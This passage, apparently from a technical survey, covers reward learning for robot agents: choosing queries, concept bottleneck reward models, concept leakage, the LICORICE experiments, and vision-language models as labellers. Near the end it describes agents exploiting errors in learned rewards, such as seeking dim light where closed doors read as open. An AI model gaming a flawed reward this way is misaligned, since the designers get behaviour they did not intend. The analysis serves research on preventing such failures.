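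This way, people judge only real images, so they never see an impossible event caused by an error in the dynamics model. But UBP2 lacks the safety that motivated ReQueST, because the agent has to visit uncertain states before anyone can label them.

On ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training. Removing both its uncertainty terms and its rule for choosing queries lowered the average to 62.6%, and two methods without a dynamics model reached about 61%. Removing only the query rule lowered UBP2's average to 69.3%, so the rule seems to account for a good part of the gain.

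The rule picks the pairs with the highest sum of the mean and the standard deviation of p, the predicted probability that the first clip wins. This is odd because it can rank a question whose answer is practically certain above one the models disagree on. If three models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the sum is about 0.83, but if all three predict 0.99, the sum is 0.99. Swapping the two clips in the second pair would lower its score to 0.01. The rule did beat disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them, but it isn't obvious that it did so by getting more informative answers.

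All these results used measurements of the robot's body. Nabail and colleagues used images instead for two tasks, with five runs each, and extracted features with DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on photographs. UBP2 beat the methods without a dynamics model on a walking task and lost to them on a running task.

They also tried making the trained agent cautious by subtracting the uncertainty terms instead of adding them, and its success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. The agent's uncertainty helped it explore but was apparently a poor measure of risk. This is a reason to have a person label dangers instead of assuming that unfamiliar states are dangerous.

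### What better video models change

Rahtz and colleagues blamed most of their agent's mistakes on blurred predictions. More data would have helped only up to a point, and they expected progress to come from better video generators, which now exist. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes methods that use large pretrained generators to simulate how a task might unfold, including behaviour outside the range of the recorded data. A generator trained on many videos of cups breaking might show a robot dropping a cup, even if no robot in the lab has ever dropped one.

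Pretraining shifts the need for data more than it removes it. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, a world model that trained on over a million hours of video and still needed recordings of robots. Imagined runs are also limited by where they start. In *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators* (2025), each run begins from an observation that the agent has collected. The program favours observations that seem more valuable for learning, but a danger many steps away from all of the collected observations is still hard to reach.

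Sharper video also makes mistakes harder to notice. A person will skip a clip that dissolves into coloured patches, but may confidently label one in which a cup bounces off a stone floor unharmed. Researchers have begun to build models that detect such errors. *WorldPhy* (2026) introduces a model that scores the physical plausibility of generated robot videos. The paper compares the model's scores with people's choices between 50 pairs of videos, then between 50 more pairs from generators not used in training. *WorldReward* (2026) uses 50,000 pairs of generated videos to train a model that judges, among other things, whether a video follows the specified camera movements.

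Both models evaluate the generator rather than an agent's behaviour. They could filter out implausible clips before a person sees them, which is the purpose of λ in ReQueST, but choosing among the remaining clips would still require another method.

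## Concept labels as parts of a reward function

A reward model can use concept labels, such as whether a door is open, through a concept bottleneck. One function, g, maps the image to a list of named concepts, and a second function, f, computes the reward from that list alone:

r(o) = f(g(o)).

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that almost any network can take this form. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that pulls each unit's output toward its concept's label.

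### A door, a key and a goal

Suppose an agent has to carry a key through a door to a goal, and the reward is

r = 3 × (door open) + 1 × (holding key) − 0.5 × (distance to goal).

In one image the door is closed, the agent holds the key and the goal is 4 steps away. The model gets the key and the distance right but gives the door a 90% chance of being open.

| Concept | True value | Predicted value | Weight | Effect on the reward |
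| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door open | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | +2.7 |
| Holding key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to goal | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The reward should be −1, but the model predicts 1.7. Each mistake about a concept changes the predicted reward by the mistake's size times the concept's weight, so an equally large mistake about the key would have changed it by only 0.9.

A person who saw only the number 1.7 might suspect a mistake but couldn't tell where it came from. With the list, the person sees "door open: 0.9" next to a picture of a closed door and sets the value to 0, and f then returns −1. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it corrects the reward of only that image. To repair the door predictor, the program has to add the person's answer to the training data, which can then improve the predictions for other pictures of doors.

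### What each label constrains

A reward label of −1 for this image means only that the three terms add up to −1. An open door, no key and a distance of 8 would also give −1, as would a closed door, no key and a distance of 2. A model can therefore fit the reward label while making two mistakes that cancel. A concept label for one term makes a mistake in that term detectable, but mistakes in the other two can still cancel.

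Concept labels don't constrain the weights, which have to come from reward labels, comparisons or the designer. There are only three weights, so if the concepts are known exactly, three exact reward labels for sufficiently different images determine them. Most of the budget can then go to recognising concepts.

People can also say which features mattered to them, and this constrains the weights more directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. If someone prefers one mushroom because of its colour, swapping any combination of the other five features between the two mushrooms should not change the answer, so one explained comparison yields up to 31 extra ones. Reward models trained on these extra comparisons and on feature-by-feature comparisons needed fewer examples than models trained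 on plain comparisons, especially when few features mattered.

In a study with 36 participants, people who only compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer than those who gave plain comparisons. People who also described what mattered did not take significantly longer, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The models received lists of feature values, so they did not have to recognise the features in images.

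### Choosing an image and a concept

With concept labels, each candidate query pairs an image with a concept. A pool of 10,000 images and ten concepts contains 100,000 candidates, and the most useful concept to ask about may differ between images.

Concepts have different units, so their variances are hard to compare directly. Suppose the model gives the door a 90% chance of being open and the key a 50% chance of being in the agent's hand, and its estimate of the distance has a standard deviation of 2 steps. The variances are 0.09, 0.25 and 4. If the errors are independent, each concept adds its variance times its squared weight to the variance of the reward, which gives 0.81 for the door, 0.25 for the key and 1 for the distance. The key is more uncertain than the door, but an answer about the door removes about three times as much variance from the reward. The choice of units doesn't affect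 these contributions. Measuring distance in half-steps would quadruple its variance but halve its weight, so its contribution would still be 1.

Some answers also take longer to give than others. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) timed people comparing pairs of generated images. People took an average of 53 seconds to give an overall preference, 13 seconds to decide which image was funnier, and 56 seconds to decide which was more distorted. Judging all eight attributes took 186 seconds, about three and a half times as long as giving an overall preference.

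### Learning spatial concepts from object positions

A concept can be simple for a person and still take a network tens of thousands of labels to learn from raw sensor data. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, reduced the number of human labels by using a simulator, which knows exactly where every object is:

1. The simulator places objects on a table, and the person says whether a concept applies, for example whether the mug is near the can.
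2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes.
3. This network labels 80,000 new simulated scenes.
4. A larger network learns to predict those labels from what a camera would see.

After training, the robot needs only the larger network. That network's input was a point cloud, the set of 3D points on the visible surfaces of the objects, rather than a photograph. A program answered the queries in place of the person.

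The researchers taught nine concepts, including "above", "near" and "upright", and compared three types of query. In a demonstration query, the person arranges the objects and labels the result. In a label query, the robot proposes an arrangement and the person answers yes or no. In a feature query, the robot asks about the concept itself, such as whether the objects' sizes matter. If the person answers no, the sizes are removed from the small network's input.

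For label queries, the robot chose the arrangements. It could generate them at random, search for one where the small network's output was close to 0.5, or slightly alter an example of the rarer answer, usually "yes". The last option addresses a shortage of positive examples. For seven of the nine concepts, random arrangements contained on average only 0.08 positive examples for every negative one, so 500 random questions would get about 37 "yes" answers.

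Active selection helped most when positive examples were rare. Random questions already worked well for "near" and "forward", where positives were common. Altering known positives generally helped, especially with few labels. No other rule was best for every concept, but a random mixture of uncertain and randomly chosen arrangements was the most consistent. Feature queries sped up learning for all nine concepts.

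After 500 label queries, the full method classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts, while a network trained directly on the point clouds did little better than chance on six of the nine concepts. Automatic labelling probably made the difference. Better-chosen queries cannot explain most of the gap, because the direct network also failed on those six concepts when both methods received the same balanced demonstrations.

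Demonstrations were more informative per answer, and with them the method reached 80% after 200 queries. Bobu and colleagues suggest that teaching this way might take less time overall, but it would take longer at the speeds they report. An expert needed ten minutes for 100 demonstrations and two minutes for 100 labels, so 200 demonstrations would take 20 minutes and 500 labels would take ten.

The method tolerated up to about 10% wrong answers, but it works only for concepts that the simulator's data can express. Object positions determine whether a mug is near a can, but a simulator may have no variable for whether a cloth looks neatly folded.

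### Choosing concept labels for a reward model

Bobu and colleagues taught each concept separately. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) chose which concept labels to collect for a complete reward model. They tested the model on text rather than images. It predicts which of two chatbot responses to a prompt is better. Its reward is a weighted sum of ten concepts, such as helpfulness, correctness and readability, with weights that depend on the prompt. For each concept query, GPT-4o, in place of a person, judged which response was better on one concept.

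They compared four rules for choosing pairs of example and concept:

- random selection
- concept variance, the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about how much the two responses differ on a concept
- an influence score, which measures how far the predicted reward difference would move if the concept took a fixed high or low value, plus 0.1 times the variance
- expected information gain about the concept label.

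Over five random seeds, information gain raised concept accuracy fastest and the influence score came second. Variance alone made no significant difference. Preference accuracy stayed about the same under every selection rule.

The paper gives the formula for information gain with its sign reversed, as the mean entropy minus the entropy of the mean. This quantity is never positive and is zero when all the models agree, so choosing the highest values would select the least informative questions. The reversed sign is presumably a misprint, since selecting questions this way would be unlikely to produce the fastest learning.

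The flat preference accuracy is surprising because Laguna and colleagues built the preference labels as a weighted mixture of the ten concept scores. The concepts therefore contained everything that determined the preferences, and more accurate concept predictions should have had an unusually good chance of improving the reward. The researchers suspect noisy or biased feedback. Another possible explanation is that the model also trained directly on preference labels, which constrain only the weighted sum of the concept scores, so errors in individual scores could cancel. In that case, the selected concept labels made the model's explanations more accurate without improving its choices. They might still help if someone changed the weights, because the errors would no longer cancel, but the experiment did not test this.

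When Laguna and colleagues used text features from a newer language model, which had probably seen the dataset during training, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. If an encoder already represents the concepts, no selection rule can improve the results much.

### Rewards for images made of named parts

Most robot reward models in Liang and colleagues' survey output a single score, but ReWorld scores robot videos on four aspects. Rewards with named parts are easier to find in image generation, where the "agent" is a program that draws pictures from a text prompt.

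*VisionReward* (2024) uses a checklist of about 60 yes/no questions, each with its own weight. Several of them are steps on one scale, such as whether the image is very clear, whether it is clear, and whether it avoids being blurry. A "yes" to the first almost always means a "yes" to the other two, so a good selection rule would not ask them after that answer. In *RubricRM* (2026), the model writes a new list of criteria and weights for every prompt, scores two images on each criterion, and prefers the one with the higher weighted sum.

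Work on robots and other agents mostly uses concepts for decisions rather than rewards. *ConceptTree* (2026) maps a robot's camera images to named concepts to explain its actions, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically picks the concepts that matter for an agent's choices. LICORICE likewise puts its bottleneck in the policy.

### When a concept is missing

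A concept bottleneck model can only reward the concepts on its list. Collins and colleagues tested how much this limit matters on about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for satisfaction. One reward model learned directly from the ratings. The others first predicted up to 12 concepts, such as "photorealistic" and "chaotic", and then combined them into a reward. Other AI models supplied the concept labels.

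The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even before counting the effort of collecting the extra labels. To find out why, Collins and colleagues replaced the ratings with an artificial rule that used only three concepts: whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A bottleneck with exactly these three concepts beat the direct model. Adding the other concepts helped little, and a bottleneck with only the other concepts did far worse than the direct model.

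So concept labels can make learning more efficient if the list of concepts is right, but with real people nobody knows the right list in advance. The first result may also have occurred because the concept labels did not match human judgement or because the final layer was too simple. The practical harm may have been small, since people who compared images favoured by the direct model with images favoured by a concept model chose each about 25% of the time and were unsure the rest of the time.

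A robot can detect that a concept is missing from its list when the listed concepts cannot explain a person's answer. In Bobu and Tomlin's *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person corrects a robot's movement. If no combination of known features accounts for the correction, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature by guiding the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. To teach the distance to a laptop, the person would move the arm from right above the laptop to well away from it. This method took less data than learning a reward from full demonstrations without named features, and the reward generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a reward from scratch, one feature at a time.

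### When a concept carries hidden information

Many bottleneck models hide a missing concept. Suppose some rooms contain lava, but "lava" is not on the list. If g and f train together to predict the reward, g can output 0.95 for an open door in a safe room and 0.65 for an open door in a room with lava. Both outputs count as "open", so concept accuracy is perfect. With a weight of 10, the difference between them lowers the reward by 3 when there is lava. A person who sees 0.65 beside a door that is plainly open will set it to 1. This correctly labels the door but makes the reward less accurate, because it raises the reward by 3.5 and removes the penalty for lava.

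In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage as information in a predicted concept, about the final answer or other concepts, that the true concept doesn't contain. Measuring accuracy doesn't detect it. They trained two models on simple images of 3D shapes that both predicted every concept and final label correctly, but on a score for how badly a model responds to corrections, one got 0 and the other 0.674.

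Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model compared. Leakage also tended to increase when f was too simple. If an open door is valuable only while the agent holds the key, no weighted sum of "door open" and "holding key" gives the right reward, so training pushes g to encode the combination in one of the two values. Adding "door open and holding key" as a third input to f would avoid this.

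The strictest remedy is to train g and f separately on true concept labels and to round every yes/no concept to 0 or 1. The lava then has no effect on the reward, which is an error but at least a visible one. Separate training can also reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' tests on bird photographs with 112 concepts, a separately trained bottleneck named the wrong species 24% of the time, a jointly trained one 20%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. In their tests on knee X-rays, where radiologists use the ten listed concepts to grade the disease, the separately trained bottleneck was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

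In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the same bird photographs. A classifier that received the true concept labels for each image identified 37.5% of the birds, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the gap comes from errors in the labels, but much of the models' information comes from parts of the image unrelated to the named concept. When the researchers restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the models used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings and tail.

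One cause is specific to this dataset. In the usual version, every bird of a species gets the same concept labels, whether or not the photograph shows the feature. Labelling each image separately avoids this, but an agent's images also contain strong correlations. If the door is open in every image taken from the second room, a model that predicts whether the door is open can learn to recognise the room instead. Choosing questions on which the models disagree won't reveal this error if all the models have learned it.

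*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because no realistic list of concepts is complete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model without leakage reached 48% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73% and predicted the named concepts about equally well. It also responded well to corrections, because its training included an extra loss on examples with the correct concept values filled in. For each species, about four of the five most important inputs were the same in both models.

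This argument works well for bird classification but less well for rewards, because an agent searches for whatever raises its predicted reward. If 500 unnamed numbers affect that prediction, the agent may find images where those numbers are wrong, and a person who checks the list of concepts won't notice the error.

### When the image does not show the concept

Some concepts have a definite value that the current image cannot show. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describe a car that loses reward for running a red light but has only a forward-facing camera. When the car reverses through a junction, the light is out of view. If the light is green more often than red, a program that rounds each concept to its more likely value will label the unseen light green, so the car loses no reward and has an incentive to reverse through every junction.

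Keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them can also fail. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot waits outside a kitchen where the dishes have a one-in-three chance of already being clean. The robot neither sees nor washes anything for five time steps. If the program treats each step as a new, independent chance, the probability that the dishes have been clean at some point still rises to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%.

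More labels for the same kind of image would fix neither case, because the person answering can't see the traffic light or the dishes either. Forcing them to answer yes or no would add guesses to the training data. The image judge in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) can answer "irrelevant" instead of yes or no when a question does not apply or can't be answered from the image. An agent that received this answer would have reason to show the person a longer clip or a different view.

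## Sequential, random and disagreement-based selection of concept labels compared

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, compared sequential, random and disagreement-based selection side by side on image input. Their agent acts through a concept bottleneck, with f now picking the action:

π(o) = f(g(o)).

The agent learns a policy this way rather than a reward function. The environment supplies the true reward at every step, and the annotator answers only questions about concepts. Ye and colleagues therefore measured normalised return and concept error, which do not directly show how accurate a learned reward function would be. But the concept predictor g does the same thing in both settings, so much of the method could be used in a reward model.

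### How LICORICE spends its labels

LICORICE divides the label budget over several rounds. Each round works like this:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program accepts each image into the candidate pool with a small probability.
2. The program trains five concept models on the labels collected so far.
3. It requests labels for the candidates on which the five models disagree most, using the variation ratio for categories and the variance for numbers.
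4. It trains the concept predictor g on the enlarged set of labels, then freezes it.
5. The policy trains on the frozen predictor's outputs, with the environment's own reward. The improved policy collects the candidates for the next round.

The rounds let the program label situations that an untrained agent rarely reaches. In PixelCartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and it sees only images. An untrained agent usually drops the pole within a few dozen steps, before the cart can drift toward the edge of the track, where a better agent may well end up. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the early images seldom show an open door.

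Step 1 uses the same random acceptance filter as the earlier calculation with the robot's frames, but here the filter comes before the disagreement score.

Freezing g gives the policy stable inputs. If the prediction for "door open" moved from 0.2 to 0.8 on the same image while the policy was learning, the policy would have to relearn how to interpret it. Freezing also prevents the leakage caused by joint training. However, g cannot improve during a round, even if the policy reaches places where g's predictions are poor.

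### The three baselines

Sequential-Q requests all its labels at the start, taking images in the order they appear. Disagreement-Q also requests all its labels at the start, but chooses the images using the same disagreement score as LICORICE. Random-Q decides at random at each step whether to request a label.

Random-Q also collects its labels early in training. With an acceptance probability of 0.02, it would use 500 labels in about 25,000 steps, less than 1% of the 4 million training steps. A difference between Random-Q and Disagreement-Q therefore probably has little to do with how good the policy was when the images were collected.

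Comparing Sequential-Q with Random-Q mainly shows how much it helps to spread the labels out, while comparing Disagreement-Q with LICORICE mainly shows how much it helps to request more labels once the policy has improved.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PixelCartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 500 |
| DoorKey | Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 300 |
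| DynamicObstacles | Reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles | 300 |
| Boxing | Outbox an opponent in an Atari game | 3,000 |
| Pong | Win rallies in an Atari game | 5,000 |

Ye and colleagues report that LICORICE needed no more labels than this to avoid a loss of performance. The numbers are small, but an image can take a while to label. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses 12 features to describe a grid world with a key and a door, including the positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction, and whether the door is open. A person labeling all 12 features in 300 images would give 3,600 answers.

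### Disagreement at the start can lose to random selection

In two environments, choosing images by disagreement at the start gave a lower return than choosing them at random.

| Environment | Random-Q | Disagreement-Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Boxing | 0.96 | 0.83 |

So an ensemble and an acquisition function are not enough to beat random selection, even when both rules buy their labels early in training.

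One explanation comes from image classification. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) cites two studies in which uncertainty-based rules did much worse than random selection when there were few labels, presumably because a model trained on so little data cannot estimate its own uncertainty. Rules that choose typical images do well with few labels but fall behind once labels are plentiful. Nobody knows in advance how many labels are needed before uncertainty-based rules do better, since that depends on the data and the network.

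This fits DoorKey, with its 300 labels, but not Boxing. Ye and colleagues also tested Boxing with smaller budgets, and there Disagreement-Q beat Random-Q at both 1,000 and 2,000 labels. It lost only at 3,000, when its uncertainty estimates should have been at their best. (One table caption gives the main Boxing budget as 300, which would fit the explanation nicely. The rest of the paper has 3,000, so the caption is almost certainly a misprint.)

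Chance is a simpler explanation for the Boxing result. Each average comes from five runs with different random seeds, so the gap of 0.13 in both environments is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.09. It's safer to conclude that early disagreement has no dependable advantage than that it does harm.

If unreliable scores are the problem, Bae and colleagues offer a remedy that LICORICE doesn't use. Their rule asks how much uncertainty a label would cover, counting the images around the candidate as well as the candidate itself. For a candidate x, the score is

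(1/N) Σ U(xₙ) × max(k(xₙ, x) − kₙ, 0),

where the sum runs over the N images in the pool, U is the model's uncertainty about an image, k is the similarity between two images on a scale from 0 to 1, and kₙ is the similarity between image xₙ and the nearest image that already has a label.

Suppose the pool contains one frame with a rendering glitch, with an uncertainty of 1, and ten nearly identical views of a half-open door, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. None of them resembles a labelled image. Ignoring the constant 1/N, the glitch scores 1 and each door image scores about 5, because its label also helps with the other nine. A rule based on uncertainty alone would pick the glitch.

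The method also adapts to the number of labels. When there are few, a calibration step makes the uncertainties nearly equal, so the rule mostly picks typical images. As labels accumulate, the calibration leaves larger differences between the uncertainties, and the program shrinks the distance within which images count as similar, so the rule gradually becomes plain uncertainty sampling. On several collections of photographs, the method matched or beat the best existing methods in essentially all cases, with few labels and with many. An agent's images are a harder test because the pool of images changes as the policy changes.

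### Pong: similar returns, very different concept errors

In Pong, the returns were all near the maximum, but concept error ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. The returns therefore did not reflect how much the choice of images affected the concept predictors.

A policy can do well with inaccurate concepts because it learns from the predictions rather than the true values. Suppose g always reports open doors as closed and closed doors as open. Its error on that concept is 100%, but its predictions still distinguish open doors from closed ones, so the policy learns that "closed" means the agent can walk through. Errors hurt the policy when they make situations that call for different actions look the same.

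*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts* turns this into a measure. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q over all actions:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error ε is the largest such distance between any two states with the same concept values. If ε is small, the agent can safely treat such states alike, and the best policy based on the concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy overall. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 200.

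Average concept error doesn't determine ε. Any mistakes the predictor makes could in principle make the two most different states look identical. Ordinary networks are unlikely to reach this worst case, but the same weakness let the wall image go unnoticed in an average over 100 rewards. LICORICE's disagreement score also has this weakness. In DoorKey, it gives no more weight to whether the door is open than to a detail that no longer affects what the agent should do.

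Comparing only final returns can also miss benefits earlier in training. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts* varied the accuracy of the concepts in MiniGrid and found that more accurate concepts mainly let the policy reach the same performance in fewer steps, while using more concepts raised the performance it could eventually reach. Better labels in Pong might likewise have saved training time without changing the final score.

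The accuracy needed depends on the task. In the same study, policies whose concept predictors were 95% accurate scored 93 out of 100 in MiniGrid, but 95% was not sufficient in Pong. Policies in LICORICE had near-perfect returns in Pong. Those in the later study may have needed more accurate predictors because they received only a selected subset of yes/no concepts, such as whether the paddle is above a certain height, and so had less information to make up for an error.

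### What each part of LICORICE contributes

Ye and colleagues also removed one part of LICORICE at a time. One version uses the whole labeling budget in a single round, another collects candidates without random acceptance, and a third keeps both parts but selects images without the disagreement score. Because the third version still requests new labels as the policy improves, comparing it with full LICORICE tests active selection more cleanly than comparing Random-Q with Disagreement-Q.

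In DynamicObstacles, this third version's normalised return averaged 0.58 over five runs, compared with 0.99 for the full method. The difference suggests that active choice accounts for about two fifths of the full method's return, but this estimate is uncertain because the third version's standard deviation was 0.53.

Such a large spread means that the runs fell into two groups. If two runs scored 0 and the other three about 0.97, the average would be 0.58 and the standard deviation 0.53, as reported. Agents without active choice would then have learned the task almost perfectly or not at all. An agent would score 0 in this environment if it dodged the obstacles forever and never reached the goal.

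On this reading, active choice prevents failed runs and barely changes the successful ones. That would be valuable to a person who labels 300 images for a single training run. But the evidence is only two failures in five runs without active choice and none in five with it. If both versions were equally likely to fail and two of the ten runs did, both failures would occur in the version without active choice 22% of the time. So the drop from 0.99 to 0.58, the most striking number in favour of active selection, could easily be luck.

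The ablation and baseline results are consistent. Disagreement-Q selects actively only at the start, and it did worse than random selection in DoorKey and Boxing. LICORICE applies the same score repeatedly to images from the policy it is currently training, and it did well. It seems plausible that active selection works better when the image pool is updated as the agent learns.

### How far five runs can be trusted

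*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 guide to such experiments, warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed. Results split between 0 and 0.97 are an extreme case of this skew. If a method fails in 20% of its runs, five runs will show no failures about a third of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

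*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives an idea of how quickly the uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. It used 20 seeds in each of eight environments and calculated the 95% confidence interval around the average final score. Averaged over the tasks, the interval extended about 90% of the score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. If LICORICE's environments were similar, Disagreement-Q's 0.83 in Boxing would have a margin of about 0.18 on either side, and Random-Q's 0.96 would fall within that range.

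A narrow interval isn't always reliable either. In two of the CRAX tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A small standard deviation over five runs can also be due to chance, especially for a method that usually works but occasionally fails completely.

### Who gives the labels

In the main comparison, a program read the concept values from the environment, so every label was correct. People would find some of these labels easy, such as whether a door is open, and others nearly impossible. Two of the four quantities that describe a cart and pole are speeds, which a person would have trouble estimating even from several frames. Their mistakes would probably not be spread evenly, since images on which five models disagree may also confuse people. Disagreement-based selection could then collect more wrong labels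 than random selection, which a test with perfect labels cannot show.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model released that year, to label the concepts in place of the program. They found it effective in some cases and imperfect in others. Newer systems use stronger annotators; *ConceptTree*, for example, uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether each concept holds in the robot's camera image.

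If an automatic label costs a fraction of a cent, researchers can buy many more, so they have less need to select queries to save money, and the main concern becomes the labels' accuracy. More rounds do not help with a systematic mistake. If the annotator always places the key one square too far to the left, all five concept models will learn this, and their disagreement won't reveal it. The policy may still compensate, as with the reversed door, because the mistake is consistent. Random mistakes are harder to compensate for, but they are more likely to make the models disagree.

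*CDE* (2025), a method that uses concepts to guide an agent's exploration, treats a vision-language model's output as noisy training data instead of feeding it directly to the policy. The paper also notes that LICORICE, whatever annotator it uses, needs a list of concepts in advance, and that the right list may differ between environments. CDE uses segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object, because they do not need a new list for each environment. Masks locate objects but do not show properties such as whether a door is locked.

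### What carries over to learning a reward

The selection procedure would need almost no change for a reward model with a concept bottleneck. The concept labels could be collected in the same rounds, and freezing g during each round would help as well. If f is also frozen, the policy has a constant objective until the next labels arrive.

The returns in LICORICE do not carry over to a reward computed from concepts, because LICORICE keeps correcting the policy with the true reward. Suppose g classifies closed doors as open in dim light. An agent that learns from the true reward walks into the door, gains nothing, and can learn to do something else if the other concepts let it recognise the situation. If the reward is instead computed from the concepts and gives 3 for an open door, as in the earlier example, the agent collects 3 at every step it stands in front of a closed door in dim light.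 Nothing in its training corrects the error, so it learns to seek out dim light.

The reversed door did no harm to a policy, but a designer who had set the weight for an open door to +3 would get an agent that closes doors. If f instead learned its weights from reward labels on the predicted concepts, it could adapt by making this weight negative. Near-perfect returns in Pong with concept errors of up to 0.60 therefore do not justify accepting such errors in a reward model. Concept error is more relevant than return for judging a reward model, but it does not distinguish harmless mistakes from those the agent will exploit.

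The best labels to request may also differ. A policy needs concepts that separate situations calling for different actions. The direction of a prediction error matters for a reward model but not for a policy, so a selection rule for reward learning has reason to check apparent successes, as VICE-RAQ does, as well as images on which the models disagree. LICORICE didn't need to check apparent successes, and its experiments don't test such queries.

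Laguna and colleagues ran the closest test of concept selection in an actual reward model, using text. Variance did poorly there, but this is weak evidence against LICORICE's use of variance for numerical concepts, because the test used one network's own estimate of its uncertainty, while LICORICE measures how far five separately trained models differ. Preference accuracy was flat in that test, much like returns in Pong.

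## Vision-language models as answerers

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can replace the person in most of the queries described so far, as GPT-4o did in LICORICE. A program can then collect tens of thousands of answers, but many of them may be wrong. The main limit is now the number of correct answers, and the selection problem becomes deciding which queries still need a person.

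### Comparing two images against a description

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) keeps the usual comparison loop but uses a vision-language model, mostly Gemini Pro, to do the comparing. The designer writes one sentence about the goal, for example that the cube should be as close to the hole as possible. The program then draws two images at random from those the agent has collected and prompts the model twice. The first prompt asks it to describe both images and compare them with the goal. The second includes this description and asks whether the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no discernible difference. The program discards pairs labeled as having no discernible difference and fits a reward model to the rest.

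On six of seven simulated tasks, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons by the true reward. Asking the model for a score between 0 and 1 did worse on every task. In the drawer task most of the scores were 0, and the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything. The tests were somewhat easier than they would be with a real camera, because the simulator made the robot arm transparent in three tasks so that it didn't distract from the objects. The policies also received measurements, and only the reward model learned from images.

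*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) compares clips instead of single images and shows the model the first, middle and last frames of each. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the original method to recorded behaviour, again with random pairs.

Random pairs suit these models well. Wang and colleagues found that labels were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in true progress. A random pair often shows a closed drawer next to an open one. A rule based on disagreement is more likely to pick two drawers that are almost equally open, where the model errs most. Wang and colleagues left active selection to later work and suggested looking for queries that are both informative and easy.

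### Why active selection collects more wrong labels

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 images, an error rate of 10%. If 80 of those mistakes are among the 200 hard images, the error rate is 40% on the hard images and 2.5% on the 800 easy ones.

A random sample of 100 images would contain about 10 wrong labels. Now suppose a disagreement rule picks 90 hard images and 10 easy ones. The expected number of wrong labels is

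90 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.025 ≈ 36.

So a model with 90% accuracy is right only 64% of the time on the questions it is actually asked. B-Pref's Mistake teacher doesn't reproduce this effect, because it spreads its 10% of wrong answers evenly over all queries.

Wrong labels also make the right ones much less informative. If yes and no are equally likely, a correct answer provides one bit. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time provides only 1 − H(0.4) = 0.029 bits, where H is the entropy from the earlier formula. On the hard images, one correct answer from a person therefore provides as much information as about 34 answers from the vision-language model. The vision-language model is reliable on the easy images, but the reward model usually doesn't need labels for those.

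The same concentration of errors means that a person removes more wrong labels by answering the selected queries than by answering random ones. If a person correctly answers the 100 selected queries and the model labels the other 900 images, about 64 wrong labels remain, compared with 90 if the person answers 100 random queries.

### Reward models trained in advance

Another option is to train a vision-language model to give rewards for many tasks, then use it on a new task without asking anyone anything. Lee and colleagues did this with RoboReward, trained on 45,072 robot videos scored from 1 to 5.

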